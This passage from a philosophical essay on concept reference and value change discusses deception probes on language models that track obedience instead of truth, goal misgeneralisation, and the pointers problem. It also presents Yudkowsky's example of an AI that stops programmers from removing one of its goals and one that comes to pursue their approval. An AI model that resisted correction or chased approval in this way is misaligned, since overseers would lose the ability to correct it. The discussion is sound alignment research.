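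They also separated truth from obedience. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. Nearly every published probe ranked the obedient wrong answers as more truthful. Their results for the model Llama 3.3 70B include these AUC figures:

| What the probe learned from | True and false answers after different instructions | Both after the same instruction | Truth against obedience |
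|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict supplied facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, with some orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe built by von Klinski and colleagues, which succeeds because of its training data. The other probes learned from examples in which telling the truth and following the instruction usually went together. The new one also learned from questions in which following the instruction meant giving the wrong answer.

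*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents an extreme case. A model receives a secret 0 or 1 and must tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies gets the same labels whether they stand for the true number or for the answer the task prescribes, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. With a rival, the true number and the prescribed answer are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1. For a model that had learned to deceive rivals every time, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

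A probe fitted on conversations of both kinds recovered the true number perfectly, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. This second probe learned from about twice as many examples, so the change of labels may not explain the whole gain. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the probe fitted on allies tracked the truth instead, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. The fitting data were equally ambiguous in all of these models, but the probes came to respond to different things.

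*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) also reports that published deception probes often raise false alarms over sarcasm, games that call for wrong answers, and an actor's rehearsal of a deceptive line. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier research found that linear probes often fail when a statement changes from affirmative to negative. By contrast, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that its probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. Their training pairs put the same statement after an instruction to play an honest person and after one to play a deceptive person. The statement's content therefore can't be the proxy, but the instruction could be. The probe in the first row of the table was trained in nearly the same way, and it failed when the instructions no longer differed.

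### Repairs and what they presuppose

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in the coin game by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that if coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level in training, the agent went on to find them anywhere. Teresa would have needed far more exceptions. This is probably because the coin is always visible, so every exception counts against the proxy and none against the coin, whereas the cloudy patches are misleading 15 per cent of the time.

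Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a detector so that its answers did not depend on whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The detector then did better in other hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* checks the images before anyone trains on them. It uses networks that each respond to one suspected shortcut. If such a network can separate the positive cases from the negative, the shortcut is present. The paper found shortcuts of sharpness and contrast in a data set assembled by computer scientists, and none in three sets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also recommends checking the data first, and notes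 that adding more data need not help.

All of these repairs need somebody who has already decided what the detector should be about. The camera's position counts as a distraction only because the doctors want to know about pneumonia. A clerk sorting the same X-rays by hospital could treat the pneumonia as the distraction. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) comes closest to doing without such a person. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. A second agent, which kept learning in those levels without any information about reward, turned back for coins in places where the standard agent stayed stuck. The researchers still count this as success because they wanted the coin.

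A repair also cannot guard against a proxy that nobody has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues had designed for known proxies, but it scored 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same instruction to play a character.

### What an intervention can show

The researchers swapped the side markers on two X-rays, kept the rest of each image the same, and watched the detector's output. This intervention applies the counterfactual test and is good evidence about what drives a detector. It is better evidence than a correlation because the marker and the disease went together in training, so only changing one of them could show which mattered.

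But an intervention can compare only the properties that someone has thought to change. Langosco and colleagues at first had two explanations of why the agent ran to the end of the level, "go right" and "go to the wall". They needed a wall with no substance to separate the two, and would have needed another experiment to test a third. A large effect from changing one property also doesn't show that nothing else matters, since a detector can respond to both the marker and the lungs, as Teresa's does. Jayabahu and *Position* both point out that a probe may find information in a model that the model doesn't use. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

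Even once Teresa knows that the metal letter drives the score, she can't conclude that the score stands for the letter. If it did, the detector would be right about every healthy patient with a letter on his shoulder, and it would not have failed in the new hospital. People say it failed because they hold it to a standard that comes from something other than what drives its score.

Cappelen and Dever make this point about a network that a designer trained to blink at pictures of stop signs. A few pieces of coloured tape on a real sign can keep the network from blinking. Such tricks reveal the complicated property of images that the network responds to, which Cappelen and Dever call *S*. But the network misclassified the picture only if it was a stop sign detector. If it was a detector of *S*, it classified the picture correctly.

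They consider avoiding the question by saying that the blinking light has no meaning and is simply evidence of a stop sign. They doubt that this works, because evidence must be reliable, and the tape shows how easily *S* or a stop sign can occur without the other. The evidence view may still be good enough for Teresa's colleagues, as long as they use the detector only in the two places where it learned. It doesn't help with the agent that wants less pneumonia, because a want has to be for something, while a score can be useful evidence without being about anything.

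It seems right to treat the agent as having failed when it collects the letters, because its builders made it to reduce pneumonia. This judgment relies on the builders' concept. Suppose the agent could reflect, and learned that it had been fighting metal letters all along. Under the causal rule, it could say that it had always wanted less pneumonia and that a proxy had misled it. It could equally say that it had wanted fewer letters and that its builders had misjudged it. The same training could lead to either answer, much as the same album led to both Yusuf's and Idris's.

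### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model could more plausibly borrow a reference than a detector could. The model uses the word "pneumonia", which people were using long before the model existed, whereas Teresa's network never used the word.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that language models' words could refer, using a story about two identical sentences. Ants crossing the sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. He has never met Peano and knows nothing else about him. His words refer to Peano because he, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man.

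Many people think a language model must be like the ants, because it learns only from strings of symbols and never touches an apple or meets a logician. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings' own histories may be enough to connect the model's words to the world, as they were for Luke. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to the community, which they don't claim to have settled. The model's fluent conversation is some evidence that it does. Cappelen and Dever also think such outputs can refer, but they believe the standard theory needs adapting first.

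Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) is a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen's 2024 article in the same journal, *Computational Linguistics*. Ostertag argues that a word's history alone does not explain its reference, because an explanation must account for why one thing happened and not another. Explaining why John developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and his friends did not requires finding something only he had, such as untreated syphilis. The history of "water" can explain why the word refers to water and not to Twin Earth's XYZ, which nobody on Earth had ever come across, but it can't explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen, since every contact with water was also a contact with oxygen.

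This is the qua problem again, and Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists would solve it. He answers that chemists use "water" for different things in different tasks. A warm bath for a flask can contain ordinary water, while a delicate experiment may need a particular mixture of isotopes. He adds that the history Kripke had in mind includes the intention to keep a reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't need them, but he doubts both.

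Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist standpoint. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the wider debate into five standard positions. These differ, among other things, over whether the causes that give a model's words their reference are inside or outside the model.

Ostertag's demand is useful to apply to Teresa's detector. Both pneumonia and the metal letter are in its history, so the history doesn't explain why its score should stand for one and not the other. Two differences between them might explain it. Teresa meant her labels to indicate pneumonia and never thought about the letter, which supports reading the score as standing for pneumonia. But changing the letter changes the score far more than changing the lungs does, which supports reading it as standing for the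 letter. Neither difference concerns which of them came first in the causal chain.

A language model can have both kinds of history at once. If it writes that it values honesty, the word "honesty" comes from people who used it for honesty, and on Mandelkern and Linzen's view that may be what the sentence is about. But training also shaped whatever makes the model give honest answers, and during training honesty may have coincided with obedience. The probes' failures show how easily obedience can stand in for truth when the two nearly always agree, though they don't prove that a model's own behaviour follows obedience. If obedience did stand in for honesty in the model, the causal rule would make honesty the object of the value it professes and obedience the object of the value it acts on.

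## What becomes of a value whose concept had no suitable cause?

Teresa's detector had two real things in its history, pneumonia and the metal letter, and the difficulty was choosing between them. Other concepts have nothing in their history much like what people take them to be about. People have loved gods, dreaded curses and tried to preserve the vital force in their bodies. Someone who stops believing in such things can still apply the causal rule, because even a false belief has causes.

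### The Lady of the spring

Branka grew up in a mountain village where many people had swollen necks. Those who drank from a certain spring every day got better, and everyone said the Lady who lived in the spring had taken pity on them. Branka prayed to the Lady, thanked her for curing her sister, and loved her more than she loved most of her relatives. Then a chemist found that the water was rich in iodide. There was no Lady, and the swellings were goitres, which often come from a lack of iodine.

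What Branka loved depends on how closely a cause must resemble the thing she believed in. If the cause has to be someone who could hear her, nothing qualifies and her value lapses. If any cause of the cures will do, she loved iodide and can still act on that value by buying iodised salt. The lenient standard preserves every value, since every concept has some cause, but it gives Branka an object she never cared about. It also gives her too many objects, because her grandmother's stories helped to cause the concept, and so did the loneliness that made her want to believe them.

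A threshold in between doesn't help much. Suppose that curing necks makes up 30 per cent of Branka's idea of the Lady, living in the spring 10 per cent, hearing prayers 25 per cent and acting out of pity 35 per cent. Iodide has the first two properties, so it scores 40 per cent. It inherits her love if the threshold is a third but not if it is a half, and nothing in the history of the concept determines which threshold is right. The weights also come from the description rule, which the causal rule was supposed to replace.

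### Ether and the cause of fall

Philosophers of science have argued over the same dilemma. Scientific realists hold that when a theory passes demanding tests, people have good reason to believe that the things it describes exist, even those nobody can see. Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that many past theories did well in tests even though their central terms referred to nothing. Several of his examples concerned ether, a medium that physicists once thought filled space and carried light as air carries sound. Physicists now explain light by the electromagnetic field, which needs no such medium.

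Hardin and Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) offers realists two replies. The first is that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. Their example is Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity come close to the truth although, they say, nothing is quite like the genes he had in mind. The second is that an old term refers if people now accept something that plays many of the same causal and explanatory roles. On that account, "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field.

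Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, answered that reference then becomes far too easy. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their natural place, Descartes by vortices of matter, and Newton by gravity. Natural place and vortices play many of the roles that gravity plays in Newton's theory, so by this standard Aristotle and Descartes were talking about gravitational attraction, which neither of their systems allowed for. All three were referring to "the cause of fall" only in the trivial sense that they wanted to explain the same thing, and people can share a problem without agreeing at all about what exists. Laudan adds that the reply deprives realists of their original argument. If a theory can succeed and its terms can refer even though its description of the unseen world is badly wrong, then the success of today's theories is no reason to trust their descriptions either.

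The first objection applies to Branka. She and the chemist both had an explanation for the shrinking necks, so they shared a problem, but that doesn't show that she loved iodide.

### The gas that Priestley breathed

In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, Kitcher (1978) argued that a term can refer on some occasions and not on others, even when the same scientist uses it.

Georg Stahl defined phlogiston as the substance that burning things give off, and many eighteenth-century chemists believed in it. There is no such substance, since burning takes up oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and obtained a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He came to think that the compound had turned into mercury by drawing phlogiston out of the air, and he called the gas "dephlogisticated air". Taken literally, that name stands for air minus something that doesn't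 exist, so it ought to refer to nothing. But Priestley also reported that mice lived well in the gas, and that after he breathed some, his chest felt light and easy for a while. He was surely talking about what he and the mice had breathed, which was oxygen.

Kitcher's solution is that each use of a term has an initiating event, the one that best explains why the speaker says what he does. When Priestley reasoned that whatever gas remained after the heating must be dephlogisticated air, Stahl's definition explains his reasoning, and his words referred to nothing. When he described the mice, his contact with the gas explains the report, and he referred to oxygen. Even "phlogiston" sometimes referred to something. For a time Priestley and Richard Kirwan believed that the gas now known as hydrogen was phlogiston, and they used the word to record its properties.

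Kitcher calls the set of events that normally initiate a community's uses of a term its reference potential. The set can grow, as it did when chemists who accepted Priestley's theory began using his term for the new gas. It can also shrink when people stop believing that the different events all involve one thing. If a term first gains a new kind of event and later loses all the old ones, its concept can change completely without any break in its history.

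This fits Branka's case better than a single verdict does. Every morning she walked to the spring with the other village women, and she used to say that she felt the Lady's company on the path. The women's presence probably explains that remark. Only the stories explain what she said when she prayed alone at night. So she might drop the prayers and keep the walks, and her attachment would have changed its object in stages.

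It is harder to say whom or what she is thanking for her sister's cure. If we replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" in Priestley's report about the mice, the report remains true and conveys what he wanted to tell us. But thanks are for someone who meant to help, and replacing "the Lady" with "iodide" leaves no one to thank. Kitcher's method is also meant for interpreting other people. It follows Richard Grandy's principle that an interpreter should suppose that a speaker's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world much as the interpreter's own are, even if the beliefs themselves are very different. A chemist and a sociologist applying the principle to Branka might well assign her love different objects, because each would judge by how their own attachments arise.

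### How much of the description has to be true?

According to causal descriptivism, a cause is suitable to be a term's referent only if it produced the phenomena that led people to introduce the term, in roughly the way they thought. The theory combines causal and descriptive conditions and was designed for things that nobody can point at. Frederick Kroon defended a version in 1985, and Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argued that some description has to help fix reference, because a purely causal theory cannot explain the clear cases in which a term refers to nothing. If "phlogiston" had meant whatever causes burning, it would have referred to oxygen rather than to nothing.

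Psillos (1999), in *Scientific Realism*, gave the work of fixing reference to the properties that make something the kind of thing it is and explain its effects. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, quotes his later and looser formula:

Term *t* refers to *x* if and only if *x* causes phenomena *Φ* and *D*(*x*),

where *D* describes how *x* brings *Φ* about. Oxygen passes the first half of the test for "phlogiston" and fails the second, because it enters a burning thing and phlogiston was meant to leave it. For ether, Psillos argues that the core of the description was that something holds the energy of light on its journey and passes it on at a finite speed. The electromagnetic field does this, so "ether" referred to the field after all.

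To test the theory on something people value, suppose Branka's brother Jakov never believed in the Lady but thought the water contained a healing force, and longed for other valleys to have it.

| Concept | Actual cause of the phenomena | How the thing was meant to cause them | Does the cause fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Oxygen | It leaves whatever burns | No |
| Ether, on a thin description | Electromagnetic field | It holds light's energy on the way and passes it on | Yes |
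| Ether, on a rich description | Electromagnetic field | It does this as a mechanical substance that fills space | No |
| The Lady | Iodide | She takes pity on people who pray to her | No |
| Jakov's healing force | Iodide | It passes from the water into the body and shrinks the neck | Yes |

The last two verdicts seem right. Jakov can send iodised salt to the next valley and get what he longed for, whereas Branka can't get what she loved from a packet of salt. But the verdict on Jakov would change if he thought of the force as life itself, which no mineral could contain.

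The two rows for ether show where the theory is weakest. If the description is too rich, almost no old term refers, and if it is too thin, the theory is as lenient as the one Laudan attacked. Psillos considers this the most serious problem for his account. He answers that scientists generally take care to attach enough description to a term to single something out, but not so much that the next discovery leaves it empty. Hao doubts that scientists have always been so careful. Early physicists firmly associated electrons with a definite position and momentum at all times, and quantum mechanics later showed that electrons don't have them.

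Hao's remedy is to include the circumstances of the experiment in the description. In a cloud chamber, a vessel in which particles leave visible trails, measurements are too coarse for quantum effects to matter, so electrons behave as if they had a definite position and momentum. The instructions for building the chamber remain correct even if the theory changes. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, instead restricts the description to the range of conditions over which the old theory is accurate. Hao replies that Priestley's phlogiston theory had no such range because it was wrong everywhere, but that his instructions for making the gas still produce oxygen.

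Branka's recipe worked too. Drinking from that spring every day shrinks a goitre, and the recipe leads to iodide. But Hao also requires the referent to have the causal properties that people attributed to it. Under this requirement, "phlogiston" still refers to nothing, and Branka's love does not pass to iodide as long as pity counts as one of the Lady's causal properties.

But pity counts there only because Branka thought it explained the cures. Suppose another woman in the village thought the Lady cured people by the touch of her hands, but loved her for her voice, which she believed she could hear in the water. A theory of reference would include the touch in *D*, because the woman used it to explain the cures. A persistence rule ought to include the voice, because she didn't much care how the cures worked. Choosing core properties for what they explain makes sense in science, since scientists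 introduce such terms to explain things, but people who come to love something usually have other purposes.

### Things that don't exist yet

Some concepts lack a suitable cause only because no one has yet come into contact with the thing. Murray Gell-Mann proposed in 1964 that particles such as protons consist of quarks, before anyone had connected the idea firmly to an experiment. Hao explains such terms using Keith Donnellan's distinction between two uses of a description. A party guest who asks about "the man drinking a martini" while looking at a man with a glass of water is still asking about that man. But the chairman of a teetotallers' union, who has only heard that somebody at the party is drinking a martini, is asking about whoever fits the description, and about nobody if no one does. In 1964 "quark" worked like the chairman's phrase, and it came to work like the guest's once experiments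 had put physicists in touch with quarks.

Values often go through the same change. A couple who long for a daughter, and imagine her as musical like her grandmother, have had no contact with her, so the causal rule can't identify what they long for. The description rule does better, because their wish is for whichever child is born and fits the description. When their daughter is born, she can't sing, but they love her anyway and wouldn't exchange her for a neighbour's child who sings beautifully. The causal rule now describes their love well, and the old description no longer determines whom they love.

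### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth 2020) raises the difficulty about missing objects for an AI trying to help a person. Wentworth treats the person as an agent whose world-model consists of variables joined by cause and effect. The agent observes only a few of them, such as the light reaching the eyes, and infers the rest. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all hidden, or latent, variables, as is nearly everything people value. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of *u*(*X*), where *X* stands for the variables in the model and *u* for how much the agent values each way they might turn out.

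People want others to be happy, not just look happy, so the AI can't rely on the person's own estimate of *X*. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If the only visible sign of a massacre is the news coverage, the AI may learn that the person prefers massacres that stay out of the news. But *X* is a variable in the person's model. If the AI plans with that model, it will repeat the model's mistakes, and a better model may contain nothing to put into *u*. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the better model, if any, correspond to the person's hidden variables, and what "correspond" means.

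The concept of a tree probably refers to something in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so anyone who studies one tree learns something about others, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this. The concept of a ghost probably has no such referent, and Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

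Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post, notes that this is close to de Blanc's ontological crisis and sketches a way to make a value apply in any model. The agent starts with a deliberately loose model, with states *S*₀ and a reward *r* for each state. Every later hypothesis about the world, with its own states *S*, must come with a map *ι* from *S* to *S*₀. The value of a state *s* is then *r*(*ι*(*s*)), so it is always defined. However, the agent can consider only worlds that have such a map. If the loose model contains just happy ghosts and unhappy ghosts, the agent can never believe in a world without ghosts. Adding a third state, "no ghosts", solves that, but somebody must choose its reward, and a person who has just stopped believing in ghosts may have no idea what it should be.

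### When the ancestors aren't watching

In a 2021 follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, Demski points out that disbelief in ghosts needn't cause any trouble, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. To bring out the difficulty, Demski supposes that the ghosts are a person's ancestors, and that a whole community justifies honesty, diligence and not killing one's relatives by the need to keep these ghosts happy.

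Suppose that Minh belongs to such a community and stops believing. If he already had a settled way of responding to the news, an AI could in principle work out what it was and help him accordingly. But Minh may not trust his own first response, any more than people trust decisions they make in the week after a funeral. Demski describes three responses that might tempt someone like him:

- He could drop the explanation and keep the values, and go on being honest and hardworking.
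- He could drop every value that he used to explain by the ghosts. He would still have physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, as long as the dancing wasn't part of a ceremony.
- He could keep some of these values and drop others, by asking which ones he would have come to hold anyway and where the belief in ghosts had warped them.

Under the causal rule, if Minh cared about honesty itself, his concept of it came from real cases of people telling the truth and lying. The ghosts only gave him a reason to be honest. He would lose honesty along with them only if all he had ever wanted from it was their approval, so the second response may discard much that was never about ghosts.

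The third response also concerns causes, but here Minh asks what caused him to value honesty, rather than what caused his concept of it, which would show what the value is about. If his parents punished lying before he had ever heard of ghosts, his belief in ghosts may not be why he values honesty. If he despises a cousin only because a medium said that the ancestors did, the belief probably produced the attitude. He can therefore use this history to decide which values to doubt, even where it can't give a value the object it lacks.

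Minh's ancestors also differ from the Lady in that they existed. His idea of his grandfather's ghost goes back to his grandfather, a man who mended boats and hated waste. On the causal rule, Minh loves this man and is wrong only in thinking that he is still watching. His love has an object, although his wish for his grandfather to be happy tonight does not. He could also take "making the ancestors happy" more loosely, as living in a way that would have pleased them, and carry on much as before. It would be odd to complain that he had attached his love to something he never cared about.

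Demski doesn't say which response is right, only that Minh needs philosophical help and that an AI shouldn't take his instinctive reaction as showing what he really values. Wentworth had suggested treating the two models as two languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure instead of acting on the least bad one, which for Branka is iodide.

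But an AI that gave up on such values too readily would also do harm. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden thing that causes sleeplessness, exhaustion and despair. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of troubles that strongly reinforce one another. If they are right, nothing matches the popular idea, and a strict causal rule would imply that a person's wish to end depression is about nothing. Surely the wish then applies to the whole set of troubles. Demski proposes that the AI use whichever model tracks depression better by the person's own standards for better tracking, just as a patient may trust a good psychiatrist's judgement over her own. This allows for discoveries that the person couldn't have made, but whether a discovery is about the thing she cared about still depends on her standards.

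*The Pointer Resolution Problem* considers how to answer someone who asks a question in terms of the soul. One could explain at length that the soul isn't what this person cares about, and talk about moral status instead. Or one could answer yes or no to what the person seems to be asking, and later steer them towards concepts that match something real. Both responses assume that the question was about something real. That may often be true of souls, since people who ask whether a creature has one may want to know how to treat it. But Branka wanted the Lady, and a kind person who steers her towards iodine or community spirit is changing the subject.

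### A mind with no history

In the opposite case, the object exists but the history is missing. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The Swampman walks home and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise them, because it has never encountered them or anything else, and that it has no thoughts.

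Suppose this happens to Marta, who has loved Daniel for thirty years. Her double climbs out of the swamp, takes the right bus and knocks on Daniel's door. Under the causal rule, the set *H* of episodes in which the double acquired and used her concept of Daniel is empty. Her apparent love therefore has no object, although she is molecule for molecule the same as Marta, whose love had one.

Teleosemantics, which explains what a thought is about by what it was shaped to do, seems to give the same result. Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, answers that "shaped" can mean two things. In the historical sense, a process such as natural selection or a person's efforts must have shaped the thing. In the structural sense, we need only be able to predict the thing best by supposing that it aims to fit the world well, just as we best predict a grandmaster's moves by supposing that the grandmaster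 wants to win. In the structural sense, the double's thoughts are about Daniel as soon as she exists. A drawback is that "1+1=2" would also mean something if drifting gas particles happened to spell it out for an instant.

Someone who prefers the historical sense can accept that the Swampman has no thoughts about anything. Demski mentions David Papineau's defence of this position, that a theory of thought has to fit the actual world and not every story people can invent. Demski also suggests a softer answer, that the double's thoughts may begin without meaning and quickly gain it, because her brain starts correcting them as soon as she looks around. Demski sees this as more a choice than a dilemma and draws no firm conclusion.

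The softer answer fits the causal rule well. Elena's concept of Anna would take decades to shift to the duplicate, because Elena had already spent ten years with her own daughter. Marta's double had never met anyone before, so after one supper this Daniel is the only Daniel she has encountered. Her love is therefore for him from the first evening, although the thirty years she remembers belong to someone else.

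The bus ride still needs explaining. She passes hundreds of people on the way to one man's door, and if he had moved house she would try to find out where he had gone, so it is hard to believe that she isn't looking for anyone in particular. In the structural sense, she can count as looking for Daniel, but it is hard to explain why she is looking for him and not his counterpart on Twin Earth, whom her thoughts fit just as well. She would be equally content to find either man, though the original Marta would not have been if she had known that there were two.

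## Is what a concept refers to a good reason for valuing it?

A good theory of reference can tell Marta that her thoughts are about the Daniel she has known for thirty years and not about his counterpart on Twin Earth. It can't tell her why she should care which of them opens the door. The causal rule has depended on a step from the one to the other:

1. An agent values something under a certain concept.
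2. The concept refers to *X*.
3. Therefore the agent should value *X*.

The conclusion also needs the premise that agents should value whatever their concepts refer to. Oscar can know exactly what "water" refers to and still have to decide whether to turn down a glass of XYZ, and learning more about the word won't help him decide. The premise can look too obvious to mention because Oscar wants water and water is H₂O, so it seems to follow that he wants H₂O.

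### Love and names

The premise looks strongest when the value is love for a person. Robert Kraut's *Love De Re* (1986), which Grau quotes at length and defends in *Love and History* (2010), compares love to a proper name. Kraut starts from Robert Nozick's remark that love, like justice, depends on what actually happened. A man may fall in love with Lisa because she is funny, but he then loves Lisa and doesn't move his love to someone funnier. Similarly, Lisa's parents may have chosen her name because of some quality she had, but the name doesn't pass to another child who has more of it. "Stapler", by contrast, applies to anything that does a stapler's job. Someone who loves only a set of qualities should likewise be content with anyone who has them.

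Kraut proposes a test in which an exact duplicate, with copies of all Lisa's memories, takes her place. If the man could transfer his love to the duplicate without any sense of loss, he loved Lisa's qualities and not Lisa herself.

Ingmar Persson objects that a thing produces its effects through its features, so if Lisa causes love, it must be love of her features. Grau replies that what starts a love need not be what the love is for. "Water" got its reference through the look and taste of the stuff but refers to H₂O. Derek Parfit held that one ought to love an exact replica as one loved the original. Grau responds with Kenneth Henley's argument that any reason for loving Lisa would apply equally to anyone else who met the same description, so no reason could justify loving her in particular. Grau concludes that such love is neither rational nor irrational. People use it to justify a great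 deal, and it needs no further justification.

This is a good defence of loving Lisa, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. Kraut's test concerns what the man would accept in her place, not what any word refers to. The same thirty years produced both Marta's love for Daniel and her name's reference to him, but neither is the reason for the other. One can also change without the other. The reference of Elena's name "Anna" drifted towards the duplicate while she went on loving her own daughter. Love can also end without changing what a name refers to. Kraut allows that every love has its limits, and if Daniel became cruel, Marta might stop loving him, but "Daniel" would still refer to him.

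Grau and Pury (2013), in *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability*, tested whether people who think about names as Kripke does also think about love as Kraut does. They told 162 people the story of Gödel and Schmidt. Ninety-six said "Gödel" refers to Gödel, and 66 said Schmidt. Everyone then imagined exact duplicates replacing various people and things, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to feel the same about each duplicate.

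| What the duplicate replaces | Mean rating, "Gödel" group | Mean rating, "Schmidt" group |
|---|---|---|
| Someone they love | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Their pet | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| An acquaintance, such as a waiter | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| A pair of shoes | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The groups differed reliably only over loved ones and pets, and by less than one point. The difference between a loved one and a pair of shoes was more than two points in both groups. A person's view of names is therefore a weak predictor of what they would let someone replace, and the kind of thing being replaced is a much better one.

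### Three ways to read a goal

Another argument for the premise starts from the possibility of error. An agent that values whatever fits its present description can't be wrong about what it values, so it has no reason to accept correction. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, worked this out for an imagined AI whose goal is "Friendliness", which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. The AI could understand that goal in three ways:

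- **It tries to achieve whatever its concept of Friendliness contains.** It can then succeed by rewriting the concept so that it contains something easy.
- **It tries to achieve the items on a list, such as granting people's requests.** It no longer gains by rewriting the list, but it will also resist anyone who wants to correct it. If the list has three goals and the programmers try to remove one, the AI expects to achieve only two of its three present goals if they succeed, so it stops them.
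- **It tries to achieve something outside itself that the list approximates.** It can then treat the list as a hypothesis and accept evidence that the list is wrong.

On the third reading, the AI has to allow for two kinds of doubt. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The chance that the plan is Friendly is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, ignoring the chance that the plan is Friendly even though the description is wrong.

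The doubt gives the AI a reason to consult people. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI is 90 per cent sure that a plan is Friendly. It thinks a programmer would call the plan Friendly 80 per cent of the time if it is and 1 per cent of the time if it isn't. If the programmer does call it Friendly, the probability that it is rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.001), or about 99.9 per cent.

This is a real advantage, and the diamond maker would share it. If its old picture of a clear, hard stone only approximated something outside it, chemistry can improve the picture without removing the goal. But the argument shows only that a goal should be about something external, not that this must be whatever caused the concept. Yudkowsky also warns that if engineers merely attach probabilities to goals, the goals will probably end up being about whatever events change the probabilities. The AI would then pursue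 the programmer's approval, much as the AI with the strawberry could pursue the button press.

### A stray letter

Yudkowsky's proposal, causal validity semantics, uses the goal's history to determine which external thing the goal is about. Suppose the AI is typing the word "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after "fr". It deletes the "q" and carries on. The letter came from an extraneous cause, meaning one that interfered between a plan and its result. A programmer's typing mistake is also an extraneous cause, as is a design that fails to do what its designer pictured. Under this proposal, an AI that finds such a cause in its own history should rewrite itself as it would have been without the interference.

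This rests on what Yudkowsky calls the rule of derivative validity, that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes. If the AI discovers that its programmers were deluded, everything it got from them comes into doubt, including their assurances that they were reliable. Anyone who offers it a purpose from some other source has to explain where that purpose gets its authority.

The rule has no starting point, however. The AI's goals can be traced back through its programmers to their ancestors, to the first molecules that copied themselves and finally to the Big Bang, when nothing was valid or invalid. If anything is valid now, something valid must at some stage have come from something that wasn't, which the rule forbids. Applied strictly, the rule leaves nothing worth wanting, and so no reason to apply it, as Yudkowsky admits. He suggests that the AI instead judge each part of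 its outlook, and its own history, by the whole of that outlook, and perhaps use the causal check only against errors it can clearly identify. He was still unsure about this.

A year later, in a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2002) was more confident and tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable". In an imagined conversation in the message, a programmer teaches the AI that horrified programmers are a sign of a mistake in its design. But the programmer allows an exception. If selfish people build an AI that grows wiser and becomes altruistic, they may be horrified even though the AI is right.

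In that case the AI's origin doesn't decide what it should value, because the AI has to judge the origin by moral standards. Similarly, parents love their children partly because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Selection had no purpose that could make the love valid, but nobody concludes that the love is worthless. An extraneous cause is a good reason to reconsider a value, as Willem should after learning about the forger, but the cause alone can't show whether to keep the value. Yudkowsky likewise concedes that the AI's having been made by people doesn't prove that it should serve human purposes.

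### The genie and the glass of water

The philosopher Stephen Stich doubts that causal reference deserves any special respect. He argued this about belief in a 1990 book, which he summarises in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (Stich 1991). He imagines a genie offering to change how someone's mind works so that she has more true beliefs. Stich thinks she won't find the offer especially tempting once she understands what truth involves.

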